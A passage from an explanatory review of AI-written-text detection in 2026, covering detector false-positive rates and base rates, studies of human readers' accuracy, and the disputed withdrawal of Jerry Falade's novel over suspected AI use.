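All three detectors did worst on imitations of scientists, missing 24% to 29% of them. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scientific prose is highly conventional, so what scientists and machines write probably overlaps more than in other fields. In such a field, a detector can avoid flagging honest writers only if it also misses many imitations.

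A detector can also fall behind when a new model comes out. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) describes a test shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.4, in which Pangram classified 66% of the model's scientific abstracts as fully human. Pangram correctly classified all 100 abstracts that people had written in 2010. Its accuracy on GPT-5.4 rose considerably after an update in May.

Economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas had already tested the same three companies' detectors at the University of Chicago in 2025, using 1,992 passages in six everyday genres, including novels, restaurant reviews and résumés. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief from the university's Becker Friedman Institute, summarises the results. Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, or the reverse, on medium and long passages, and made only slightly more errors on short ones. An open-source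 RoBERTa detector wrongly flagged about 30% to 78% of the human passages, depending on the kind of text.

Jabarian and Imas also set the detectors' thresholds themselves. When they allowed a detector to wrongly flag at most 0.5% of human writing as AI, Pangram continued to catch AI text, but the others caught far less. Jabarian and Imas then ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites machine text to evade detectors. GPTZero missed around half or more of the rewritten passages in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all of them.

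### Pangram's own figures

The lowest published error rates come from Pangram itself. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives the version released in July 2026 a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one human text in 24,000, and a false-negative rate of 0.34%. Kharisma (2026) cautions in *Pangram 4 review* that this false-positive rate applies to long English texts in complete sentences, and that the detector does worse in some other languages.

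Emi reports that an earlier version of Pangram flagged 0.032% of 25,021 texts by non-native writers, or about eight, and none of Liang's 91 essays. Pangram kept these texts out of the training data. Emi also compares Pangram with Turnitin, a company that sells its detector to universities, on texts of at least 300 words. Pangram flagged 0.02% of those by non-native writers, and Turnitin flagged 1.4%. Turnitin's rate for native writers was almost the same, at 1.3%, so its detector was less accurate in this comparison but showed little bias against non-native writers.

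These figures deserve less weight than an outsider's because a company has every reason to choose tests on which its product does well. But several outsiders have found nothing to contradict them. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no errors by either Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 0.00% for the newer Pangram 4.1, which caught 96.7% of the fully AI-written documents. Error rates can still vary with the kind of text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that an openly available version of Pangram made fewer false positives than Binoculars on .gov and .edu websites but more on .com ones.

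None of those three tests covered non-native student essays separately. For these essays, which Liang brought to wide attention, the best evidence in favour of Pangram still comes from Pangram itself.

### From error rates to accusations

Even a low false-positive rate does not tell a teacher how likely it is that a flagged student cheated. That also depends on the base rate, the share of essays that machines wrote. Suppose that a university receives 10,000 essays, that AI wrote 10% of them, and that the detector catches 90% of those. It then correctly flags 900 essays. The other 9,000 are by honest students, and the number of false accusations depends on the false-positive rate:

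| False-positive rate | Honest students flagged | Chance that a flagged essay is by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 61.3% (Liang's average for TOEFL essays) | 5,517 | 14% |
| 1% | 90 | 91% |
| 0.0041% (Pangram's figure for version 4) | fewer than 1 | over 99.9% |

A detector with a 61.3% false-positive rate is nearly useless, since a flag raises the chance that AI wrote the essay only from 10% to 14%. A teacher who acted on its flags would accuse about six honest students for every one who had cheated.

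If a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, a flag is good evidence when AI wrote 10% of the essays, but it is still wrong about one time in 11. If AI wrote only 1% of 10,000 essays, the same detector would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 99, so a flagged student would more likely be honest than not. Schnell makes the same point with a detector that is right 95% of the time about both human and AI writing. Its flags are correct only 16% of the time when AI wrote 1% of the essays, and 95% when AI wrote half.

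The last row assumes that the rate the company measured on other texts holds for student essays. A university that relied only on Epoch AI's test would have to allow for a rate of up to 0.6%, or as many as 54 false accusations.

False accusations may also fall very unevenly. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,000 honest students are non-native speakers, and that the detector wrongly flags people at the rates Liang found, 61.3% for non-native speakers and 5.2% for everyone else. It would flag 613 non-native speakers and 416 others, so a ninth of the honest students would receive about 60% of the false accusations. The same students are likely to be flagged again because they will write the next essay in much the same style, so a second flag adds less evidence than it seems to.

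Teachers can also misread the score. "98% AI-generated" looks like the probability that a machine wrote the essay, but Schnell lists several other possible meanings, such as the share of sentences that resemble a machine's. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that used Pangram on its 2026 position papers, explains that each paper's score was the percentage of its sections that Pangram had flagged. A score of 100%, which 273 of 969 papers received, meant that every section contained a good deal of AI text, not that AI had written every word.

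The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), written by Pangram's staff, strongly discourages using the detector as the "sole arbiter" of academic integrity.

### Where the old criticism still fits

The criticism made in 2023 still applies to many free and open-source detectors, especially those that use a fixed cut-off on word statistics. They are still easy to download, and a teacher looking for a free detector may well end up with one. Chambers and Kelley tried a free website as a second opinion, and it gave exactly the same scores as OpenAI's 2019 detector, which suggests it was running that detector under another name.

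The criticism that detectors mistake human writing for AI writing no longer applies to Pangram or GPTZero on long passages of ordinary English prose. The evidence for non-native writers is good but less independent, because it comes largely from the companies themselves. In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai did well on blogs and science but poorly on fiction, so novelists have more reason to object to it than scientists do.

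Even the best detectors still have difficulty with some kinds of text that leave little room for individual style. Emi reports that Pangram wrongly flagged 0.004% of academic essays but 0.23% of recipes, nearly 60 times the rate, and recommends against using it on single sentences, lists, mathematics or text that follows a template.

Verdicts of "mixed" authorship are also less reliable than verdicts of "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero both had low false-positive rates on admissions essays from before ChatGPT when only "AI" verdicts were counted, but much higher rates when "mixed" verdicts were included.

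A newer problem is that detectors flag texts that people write themselves and then have AI polish. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested this on scientific abstracts. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals from 2013 to 2015. After an AI model lightly edited abstracts from that period, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures after light editing were 80% and 49%.

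Whether these are false positives depends on what the flag is taken to mean. AI did take part in the writing, so a detector meant to find any trace of AI is right. But a teacher who reads the flag as proof that the student did not write the essay would be wrong. Non-native speakers are especially exposed to this mistake because, as Emi acknowledges, they are more likely to use ChatGPT to improve their English. In 2023, that kind of help made detectors more likely to classify Liang's essays as human, but with the better detectors of 2026, it may lead to accusations against honest writers.

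## How well human readers recognise machine writing

In the first large experiments, people did about as well as chance at telling machine writing from human writing. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people read short profiles from Airbnb, a dating site and a site for freelancers. People had written some of the profiles, and language models trained on thousands of real ones had generated the others. In the three main experiments, half the profiles were machine-made, and participants identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time.

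These results, published in a journal in 2023, are now dated. The models were GPT-2 and GPT-3, which preceded ChatGPT, and the profiles were only 30 to 90 words long. Participants agreed with one another more often than they would have by guessing. They shared beliefs about how machines write, many of them wrong, which helps explain why they failed. Neither a bonus for accuracy in the dating experiment nor immediate feedback in the freelancer experiment made a difference.

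### The cues that readers trusted

Jakesch and colleagues compared the features that made readers suspicious with the features that really distinguished the two kinds of profile:

| Feature of the profile | Readers took it as a sign of | It was really a sign of |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | a machine | a machine |
| Repetition | a machine | a machine |
| Grammatical errors | a machine | a person |
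| Long words | a machine | a person |
| Rare pairs of words | a machine | a person |
| Contractions | a person | a machine |
| "I", "me" and "my" | a person | neither |
| Talk of family | a person | neither |

Readers also gave the useful cues too little weight. Repetitive profiles had 47% higher odds of being machine-written, but only 8% higher odds of being suspected as such. A separate group of people marked profiles as nonsensical or repetitive without having to say who wrote them. Labelling the marked profiles as machine-written and the rest as human would have been right 58.8% of the time, which is better than the participants did but still poor.

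Readers who mistook rare and long words for a sign of machine writing tended to misjudge people with a large vocabulary, whereas the detectors in Liang's study tended to misjudge people with a small one. Software could therefore classify a writer as human when a reader would take the same writer for a machine, or the reverse.

Jakesch and colleagues exploited such beliefs by training software to predict readers' verdicts and using it to pick the generated profiles most likely to pass as human. New readers called 65.7% of these human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles written by people. The other 48.3% of verdicts on the human-written profiles include "not sure" answers, so not all of them are false positives. As with GPT-4.5 in the Turing test, the machine's text fitted readers' idea of a person better than real people's text did.

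In *A moral Turing test*, readers who compared moral judgments by people and by language models still relied on first-person wording as a cue, but they picked out the machine's judgments more often than chance would explain.

### Readers who write with language models

Some people are far better at recognising machine writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired five freelancers who often used language models to write or edit. Each read 300 English articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as *National Geographic*, and the other half were model-written counterparts with the same titles and subtitles. The researchers never told the readers which answers were right.

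| | Human articles called AI (of 150) | AI articles called human (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Reader 2 | 18 | 18 |
| Reader 3 | 3 | 61 |
| Reader 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Reader 5 | 2 | 10 |
| **Majority of the five** | **0** | **1** |

The five readers individually mistook human articles for machine writing in 42 of 750 verdicts (5.6%), but never more than two made this mistake on the same article, so their majority vote produced no false positives. With only 150 human articles, the majority vote's true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2%.

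Four other people, who rarely or never used language models for writing, read the first 60 articles. They labelled about 52% of the human articles and 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Yet their average confidence was 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the experts.

The novices distrusted any fancy word and any neutral tone, and they thought people made fewer grammatical errors than machines. The experts knew which words models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial". Vocabulary came up in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25% and originality in 24%. They noticed constructions like "not only … but also", lists of three items, vague and optimistic endings, and quotations in which every speaker sounded the same. One expert paid attention to invented names, which were a useful clue because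 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included an Emily or a Sarah.

The experts' knowledge of machine writing sometimes misled them. Their false positives were often articles in which journalists had used "crucial" or "delve". Reader 2, who relied heavily on such words, wrongly flagged nine of the 30 human articles in the batch that tested Claude. Reader 3 treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. This worked until the researchers switched to o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model that used both freely, and Reader 3 missed 25 of its 30 articles. The researchers then gave o1-pro a guide to the experts' clues and told it to avoid them. Reader 3 missed all 30 of the resulting articles, but a majority of the experts correctly identified each one as machine-written.

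The group had only five readers, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of them because they had similar habits to the first, who had done extremely well in a trial. Luck may have helped the first reader in the trial, but it would not have lasted through another 240 articles.

### Knowing the subject and knowing the machine

Recognising a machine's prose is a different skill from knowing a subject, because the reader must judge how likely a machine would be to write a given text, as well as how likely a person would be. A surgeon who reviews for a journal has read hundreds of surgeons' papers and knows how surgeons write, but surgical experience does not teach anyone what language models write when asked for a surgical paper.

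*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of English teachers in which experienced teachers did slightly better than novices on good essays but could not correctly classify weak ones. The study's explanation was that the experienced teachers did not realise a model can write badly on purpose.

Using AI often doesn't guarantee the skill either. Milička and colleagues tested 254 Czech speakers on passages by GPT-4o and found no link between accuracy and how often people worked with AI. Jones and Bergen also found no consistent link among their Turing-test judges. Both results may be compatible with Russell's, because someone can use a chatbot daily for recipes or code and rarely read its prose closely. Russell's five participants edited AI prose for a living or used AI to help them write. But nobody has compared these two kinds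 of user, those who work closely with AI prose and those who rarely read it closely, in a large sample.

### Lecturers, psychologists, surgeons and coaches

Professional readers often have to judge authorship without this kind of practice. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to recognise AI-made text, images or voices. In 17 of them, the researchers saw no convincing sign that people could do better than chance. In six they reported that people could. The professional groups include these:

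| Readers | Number | What they read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University lecturers | 63 | Excerpts in the style of German theses | Right on 57% of AI texts and 64% of human texts |
| Psychologists and psychotherapists | 45 | Answers to newspaper readers' questions about mental health | No reliable difference from chance |
| Oral and facial surgeons | 20 | Full research manuscripts | 54% right |
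| Medical school admissions readers | 17 | Personal statements | 56% right |
| Spine surgeons | 8 | Personal statements | Could not tell them apart |
| Shoulder and elbow surgeons | 8 | Research abstracts | Had difficulty |
| Coaches and recreational athletes | 6 | Half-marathon training plans | 67% right |
| Raters for a physical therapy degree | 2 | Personal statements | 97% and 99% right |

The lecturers did better than chance, but not by enough to justify an accusation. They mistook 36% of the human texts for AI writing. If AI wrote 10% of a set of theses and the lecturers judged them as accurately as they judged these texts, only about 15% of the theses they suspected would be by AI. This is hardly better than the 14% for the 2023 detectors on essays by non-native speakers.

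Some of the doctors may have been misled by good writing, since a reader who expects machines to write badly will attribute a well-written AI document to a person. Ramos notes that evaluators in the studies of spine surgeons, oral surgeons and medical school readers often thought the AI documents were better.

Results from the smallest groups prove little. Suppose eight reviewers each judge one text, and each has a 70% chance of being right, which would be a useful level of skill. Guessing by coin toss would give at least seven right answers, or at least seven wrong ones, 7% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, only a perfect score would therefore show that the reviewers had any skill, and they would achieve one only about 6% of the time (0.7 to the eighth power). The study would almost certainly report that experts cannot tell the difference, even though these reviewers can do so 70% of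 the time.

Real reviewers judge several texts each, which adds information, but ten verdicts from one person are less informative than one verdict each from ten people. Ramos therefore calculates the margin of error from the number of readers alone. The 95% interval runs from about 22% to 78% for eight readers who are right half the time, and from about 30% to 90% for the six coaches and athletes.

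This method is too cautious. It cannot distinguish even the two physical therapy raters from people guessing, though they were almost always right and nearly always agreed, because it allows for the possibility that other raters might be completely different. Although two raters are too few to show what raters in general can do, their results show that the task was possible.

### Writers who expect a detector

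People may write differently when they know someone will check their text. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write short opinion pieces for and against remote work with a chatbot's help. Twelve saw a notice that a detection tool would analyse the result, and nine did not. 251 judges, who did not know that both writers had a chatbot's help, compared 1,999 pairs of pieces, one from each group, and chose the one "written by a human". They chose the warned writer's piece 54.13% of the time.

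The warned writers spent about two minutes longer on each piece, but their texts were not measurably different from the other group's. Most people in each group pasted in at least one of the chatbot's replies almost unchanged, and the two groups' texts overlapped heavily in sentence length, vocabulary variety and use of "I".

One writer, who had seen the warning and never messaged the chatbot, accounts for much of the effect. Judges chose this writer's two pieces 75% of the time. Without those pieces, the warned group's share falls to 52.1% of the remaining 1,821 pairs, a lead that chance alone would produce about 7% of the time. That calculation overstates the evidence because it treats every verdict as independent. The same 41 pieces appeared in many pairs, so a few appealing ones in either group could have tipped the result.

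Removing that writer is not entirely fair, since the warning may be why they avoided the chatbot. If so, the judges were simply recognising human writing. The experiment is too small to show whether a warning also makes AI-assisted text seem more human.

### Admissions officers and the essays they suspected

Admissions officers have to judge essays without knowing how the applicants wrote them. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, submitted from 2020 to 2025. The programme explicitly banned AI from 2023. The researchers counted an essay as AI-written only if GPTZero labelled it so with high confidence.

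GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.5% to 1.4% of applicants in 2020 to 2022, when applicants could hardly have used ChatGPT, which came out one day before the 2022 deadline. The share then rose to 22% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and 56% in 2025. False positives at the old rate cannot explain that rise. However, the false-positive rate may have risen since 2022 if honest applicants have started to write more like the chatbots they read, and checking the earlier essays would not reveal this.

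Five admissions officers then read up to 100 of the essays, half of them flagged and half not, from applicants with similar backgrounds. They rated how likely each essay was to be AI-written and how good it was, both on six-point scales. When a random flagged essay is compared with a random unflagged one, the flagged essay has the higher AI-likelihood rating about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. Of the essays the officers thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero had classified about a third as human. One officer rated nearly every essay "moderately likely human".

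The officers gave much lower marks to essays they thought were very likely written by AI. Some of these essays were weaker, because an automated quality score also rated them lower, though not as low as the officers did. So the researchers compared essays with the same automated score and the same verdict from GPTZero. Each step up the suspicion scale still went with a mark about 0.12 points lower, or 0.6 points across the whole scale. GPTZero's verdict made no detectable difference to the mark. An honest applicant whose essay sounded like AI would therefore have lost about as many points as one who had used AI.

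The admissions decisions fit this pattern. Among otherwise similar applicants, each flagged essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission. The gap grew to 2.6 points when the researchers also controlled for essay quality, because the AI-written essays were better on average, which had hidden part of the difference. Applicants who used AI submitted 2.3 flagged essays on average, so their chance of admission was typically 3.5 to 6 points lower. The office did not use detection software, so the officers' suspicions are a plausible cause, but applicants who used AI may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

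The officers may still have become suspicious of essays because they disliked them. They gave both ratings after reading each essay, and the automated score may miss flaws that an experienced reader notices. Book reviews suggest that people reason this way. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers, and 4.4% of the reviews alleged that AI had written the book. These reviewers complained about shallow content more than others did, and some seemed to use "AI-generated" to mean "generic". Others had firmer evidence, such as a pasted chatbot reply or an author who did not seem to exist.

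Weaker writing seems to explain part of the low marks in the admissions study, and suspicion probably explains another part. Only an experiment that changes what readers believe about the author while keeping the text the same could separate the two effects.

### What makes a reader accurate

Practice helps if readers find out when they are wrong. In Milička's study, Czech readers saw 17 pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. Both passages in a pair continued the same text, one written by its original author and the other by GPT-4o. Readers who learned the answer after every pair were right 65.1% of the time and improved as they went on, while those who got no feedback were right 55.4% of the time and did not improve. When readers without feedback were completely confident, they were right less than half the time. Several of them were wrong so consistently that they must have been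 applying a rule backwards, which no one in the feedback group kept doing.

Feedback did not help Jakesch's participants, possibly because the models had trained on the same kind of profile they were imitating, which left fewer regular differences for readers to learn. The participants also saw only 12 profiles, one at a time, with no human text beside them for comparison.

Long sessions may undo some of the benefit. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that readers of news improved over their first 15 to 20 texts and got worse after about 30. This evidence is weak because about 98% of the texts were machine-made and the reported counts are inconsistent. The paper says that 1,054 participants judged at least five texts each, which would make at least 5,270 judgments, but it counts only 2,318. Tabach's judges showed no sign of tiring.

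The examples also have to be current. Reader 3 in Russell's study was good at recognising GPT-4o but very poor at recognising o1-pro, which came out during the study. Zhao's judges kept treating length as a sign of machine writing after GPT-5 stopped writing longer answers than people. A teacher who learned the signs in 2024 may now mostly flag students who use words like "delve" in their own writing.

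Longer texts probably make the task easier, since a model's patterns have more chances to recur. The evidence is indirect. Russell's experts read whole articles, while Jakesch's participants read a few sentences, but the studies differed in many other ways. Within Jakesch's narrow range of lengths, longer profiles were no easier to judge.

Combining several verdicts helps only if the readers make different mistakes. If five people are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. If each is right 51% of the time, as Jakesch's participants were, their majority is right only 52% of the time. Shared misconceptions would cancel that small gain. Russell's experts did well together partly because they looked at different things, such as names, quotations or the flow of the argument. The detectors in Liang's study, by contrast, often made the same mistakes.

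Russell and colleagues paid their human panel about $14 per article for five verdicts. A university could afford that for a disputed thesis, but not for every essay. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest language models now match trained detectors, with almost no false positives. One of these models costs less than three cents per document.

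## A novel withdrawn in 2026 over suspected AI use

In July 2026, the agents for Jerry Falade's first novel withdrew it over suspected AI use, after a sale reported at more than $2 million. They did so without establishing who or what had written it, although a publisher about to pay that much could afford a panel of expert readers. Nobody has publicly settled the question since, so the case can't be treated as a proven false positive or a proven fraud, but it does show how people act on a suspicion when a lot of money is at stake.

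### The auction and the withdrawal

Falade is a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University in Dallas. His novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, follows a man from Lagos who moves to Houston and gets involved with a drug cartel. Taiwo (2026), in *Nigerian author Jerry Falade loses $2m book deal over AI allegations*, reports that Marc Gerald of the agency Europa Content first read the novel in June and thought it "stunningly good". Fourteen publishers bid for it, and Minotaur Books, part of Macmillan, won. Arts Lounge NYC (2026) puts the offer at $2.4 million for two books, while Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) mentions reports of up to $4 million.

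An editor raised concerns while the agents were still selling the rights abroad. Niumata, a literary agent who had no part in the deal, gives a second-hand account in *The $2.5 Million Question*, describing the concerns as stylistic, such as odd, over-symmetrical comparisons and a certain flatness. The agents questioned Falade, who denied using AI, and they believed him. The agents say his account changed at a meeting on 29 July, and they withdrew the book.

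Their email to publishers said they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved". Falade had assured them that he had not used AI to write or edit the book, but they could no longer substantiate this. They did not say that AI had written it.

Falade says he is completely innocent. *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes him as saying that rumours started and "no one asked me anything". This conflicts with the agents' account of their conversations. Falade told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had used AI for research but not for writing. According to *Guilty Until Proven Human* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a commentary on the case, he ran an open-source model on his own computer and asked it about, among other things, the chemistry of disposing of a body. He says that time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages document the book's development.

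The agents have not explained publicly which of his answers changed. There may be an innocent explanation, in which the two sides understood the question differently. An author asked about AI in "the writing process" may say no, thinking of the sentences, and mention research only later. That would sound like a new story to a worried agent. But someone hiding heavier use might also admit to research first.

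Plagiarism Today considers it significant that the agents, not the publisher, ended the deal, since they gave up a commission of probably at least $300,000. This is good evidence that their doubts were sincere, but not that the doubts were correct. Agents also need editors to trust them on later sales, so standing by the book could have cost them more than the commission.

In August, Falade hired a lawyer and said he would keep trying to publish the novel. In mid-November, SmarterArticles still reported no tribunal and no finding of fact.

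### What each kind of evidence can show

Gerald says that Europa did not run a detector on the manuscript, but other people did. Some trade publications said they had put it through Pangram, and Falade says a journalist submitted it to detection software without his consent. The resulting report counted 18 sentences of the form "not X, but Y" and 46 em dashes. Such counts mean little without the length of the text. In a novel of 80,000 words, 46 dashes would be about one every 1,700 words, which is hardly excessive, but they would stand out in a ten-page extract. Using the counts as evidence would also require the same counts from crime novels written before ChatGPT.

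A score from a good detector is stronger evidence, since Pangram wrongly flagged none of the 165 fiction passages in Epoch AI's test. But even when the score is correct, a publisher can't tell from it who put the AI text there. Hachette cancelled *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, in March 2026. Ballard denies using AI herself but says that an acquaintance she hired to work on an earlier, self-published version did, according to the University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026). If so, the readers who suspected AI text were right, though they may have been wrong to think Ballard was responsible for it.

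Editors formed very different impressions of Falade's manuscript, with some bidding for it and one doubting it. SmarterArticles describes an experiment in which 119 people compared excerpts of about 100 words from crime novels by Agatha Christie or Dorothy L. Sayers with GPT-4.1's rewrites of them. They told the two apart correctly in 297 of 595 pairs, which is no better than guessing. A simple program that looked only at individual words was right about 98% of the time, partly because GPT-4.1 tended to replace "said" with words like "remarked". An editor with a whole manuscript has far more evidence than these people had in 90 seconds, and the practised readers in Russell's study were very accurate. An editor's doubt is therefore a good reason to investigate, though few editors can know how often their doubts are right.

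Dated drafts can show how a book developed through small changes, false starts and abandoned scenes, but they can't rule out that the author copied sentences from a chatbot. An author determined to cheat could also ask a model to write fake earlier drafts. Messages to friends are harder to backdate, but messages about the plot don't prove that the author wrote the prose.

Having drafts should help an author more than lacking them hurts, since many honest people write over the old file. Suppose half of honest novelists keep convincing drafts, and a tenth of those who had AI write the book could produce some. If the odds start even, convincing drafts raise the chance that the author is honest to 83%, while their absence lowers it only to 36%.

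Schmidt, who works in publishing, reprints a letter from the British agent Sara O'Keefe to colleagues about doubts over *Wild Horse Country*, a first novel by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens that publishers in several countries had already bought. Mertens had shown O'Keefe eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans, but O'Keefe still saw "a significant question-mark" over the book. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that Mertens denies using AI to write it.

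Schmidt asks why Pangram flagged this novel when two other detectors did not. The disagreement alone doesn't show whether Pangram made a mistake or caught something the others missed, as it did with the disguised AI text in the University of Chicago's test.

In an interview, an author can explain why a scene comes where it does or how an earlier ending went. But a person who had spent months revising a machine's draft could answer many of the same questions. An honest author under pressure can also forget things or contradict themselves. Falade's agents trusted him after one conversation but could not vouch for him after another. Interviews would be more informative if agents prepared the questions in advance and also asked them of authors nobody suspects, to learn how well honest people answer.

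### Accusations in Amazon reviews

Most suspicions about books never reach an agent. Some end up in customer reviews, such as the 863 critical ones that Dibia collected in February and March 2026. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, scored how strongly each review alleged that AI had written the book. Its verdicts matched a human's on 49 of the 50 reviews that both scored. The allegations were very unevenly spread:

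| Category of bestseller | Critical reviews | Reviews alleging AI authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 37 | 13 (35.1%) |
| Gardening | 141 | 8 (5.7%) |
| Computer security | 111 | 6 (5.4%) |
| AI and semantics | 131 | 4 (3.1%) |
| Machine theory | 99 | 3 (3.0%) |
| Motivational self-help | 110 | 2 (1.8%) |
| Programming languages | 104 | 1 (1.0%) |
| American history | 130 | 1 (0.8%) |

All 13 allegations in the first row concern three books. The two self-help allegations turned out on closer reading not to mention AI, which leaves 36 allegations. Seven of the 36 reviewers gave no evidence, 19 relied mainly on the style, shallow content or poor writing, and another seven pointed to something more concrete, such as AI-made pictures.

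Two of the accusations were certainly wrong, because the books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT. One reviewer thought most of the 2018 book was "either AI generated" or something similar. By Dibia's figures, about 1% of the critical reviews of books from before 2023 alleged AI authorship (3 of 223), compared with about 5% for newer books (35 of 640). The 1% may underestimate how often reviewers are mistaken, because some reviews of the older books probably date from before ChatGPT too, when hardly anyone would have thought of the accusation.

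For the newer books, Dibia recorded reviewers' allegations but did not establish how the books were written. Self-published books attracted more suspicion than others. They may contain more AI text, or readers may expect less of them, and the reviews fit both explanations.

Accusations had no visible effect on sales rank. The accused books had a median position of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, against 7.0 for the rest. However, Dibia sampled only bestsellers, so any book that an accusation kept off the lists would not be in the data.

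### Writers who say the suspicion is wrong

Niumata reports that Schmidt ran her own newsletter through Pangram and it scored 80% AI, although Schmidt says she wrote every word. The score for one writer's text doesn't show how often Pangram is wrong, though Niumata calls it an "eighty percent false positive rate".

Illingworth also says that a detector classifies his newsletter as AI-written, but he openly uses AI to write it, so the result may be at least partly correct. Denials are hard to weigh because honest and dishonest authors both have reason to make them.

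The case of Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza is clearer. Kundizeza, a Zimbabwean writer, won the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing and was then accused of using AI. Bartlett (2026), in *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*, reports that he has been cleared and that the affair has raised questions about racial bias and who gets to define human writing.

Falade has also raised the question of race, saying people seem to assume that a Black writer's work "could not possibly be their own" when it attracts a lot of attention. If some readers do think this way, they are making the same mistake as the judge who took Cynthia Clay for a computer. Measuring how common this is would require comparing how often readers suspect AI use in similar manuscripts by Black and white authors, since individual cases can't show it.

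### What publishers are paying for

Publishers have good reason to worry, because undisclosed AI text is common. Dibia cites a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues of 14,419 self-published novels. Books with a lot of detected AI text sold in commercial quantities, and none disclosed it. Established publishers look for new titles among self-published books, which is how Hachette found *Shy Girl*. In nonfiction, Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026) describes how readers of Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* found citations that a chatbot had invented. Invented citations are much firmer evidence than an impression of style, since anyone can check whether a source exists, but they don't show who wrote the prose.

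A publisher also needs to own what it sells, and in the extreme case it could pay millions for an AI-generated novel that anyone may copy. US copyright requires a human author, a rule the Supreme Court left in place on 2 March 2026 when it declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026) summarises a 2025 US Copyright Office report, under which AI-generated material is protected only if a human contributed enough of the expression, and writing prompts is not enough.

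Most disputes will be less extreme. Falade says he asked a model about chemistry, which would not by itself make his sentences any less his own. The human-written parts of a book with a few machine-written pages would presumably still be protected. Jane Friedman, who has written a book on the publishing industry, told KERA that nobody will know where the line is until courts have examined it.

Hachette asks authors to disclose any use of AI, according to The Washington Times (2026), and most publishing contracts prohibit AI-generated content. But authors may disagree about what they must disclose. A commentator in Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) accepts AI for spelling, outlines and research if the author discloses it, but objects to asking it for ideas. Niumata considers brainstorming with AI about a plot hole harmless.

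### Who has to prove it

How sure a publisher should be before cancelling depends on what each mistake costs. If the aim is to keep the average cost low, the publisher should cancel when the probability of fraud is higher than

cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed fraud)

This threshold is 90% if a false accusation is nine times as harmful as a missed fraud, and 10% if the reverse is true.

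When a publisher cancels an honest book, it loses whatever profit the book would have made, while the author loses the advance, the foreign sales and perhaps a career. If it misses a fraud, the publisher may own doubtful rights and face angry readers, and honest authors whose manuscripts it turned down lose too. A publisher that considers only its own losses will therefore cancel at a much lower probability of fraud than one that also considers the author's.

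Publicity can further lower the threshold for withdrawing a book. Readers had complained about *Shy Girl* for months, but according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026), Hachette did not remove it from its website until shortly after *The New York Times* approached the company with evidence.

The burden of proof fell on Falade. His agents could stop representing the book once they could no longer confirm that he hadn't used AI, without having to show that he had. Agents are entitled to do this, but outsiders can easily mistake the decision for a finding of guilt. Plagiarism Today concludes that authors are now "guilty until proven innocent", and advises them to keep notes, save every version and disclose all use of AI.

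Niumata would use a detector's score only as a reason to ask for drafts and dated files. This divides the burden more fairly if the accuser must first name the detector and the suspicious passages, so that the author has something specific to answer. Agents and publishers would also have to decide in advance what evidence would satisfy them. O'Keefe had a contract that prohibited AI, a categorical denial from Mertens and eleven drafts, but she still could not resolve her doubts.

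## How a label of human or AI authorship changes ratings of quality

Jerry Falade's agents withdrew his novel over doubts about its origin, without saying that the writing was bad. Many evaluators find it harder to separate origin from quality. The label effect is the change in a rating caused only by what evaluators hear about whether a human or an AI made the work.

To measure the label's effect, experimenters show the same work to different people and vary whether they say a human or an AI wrote it. When they assign the labels at random, a low rating cannot have caused the belief that an AI wrote the work, as it may have done among the admissions officers.

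### One story in thirty styles

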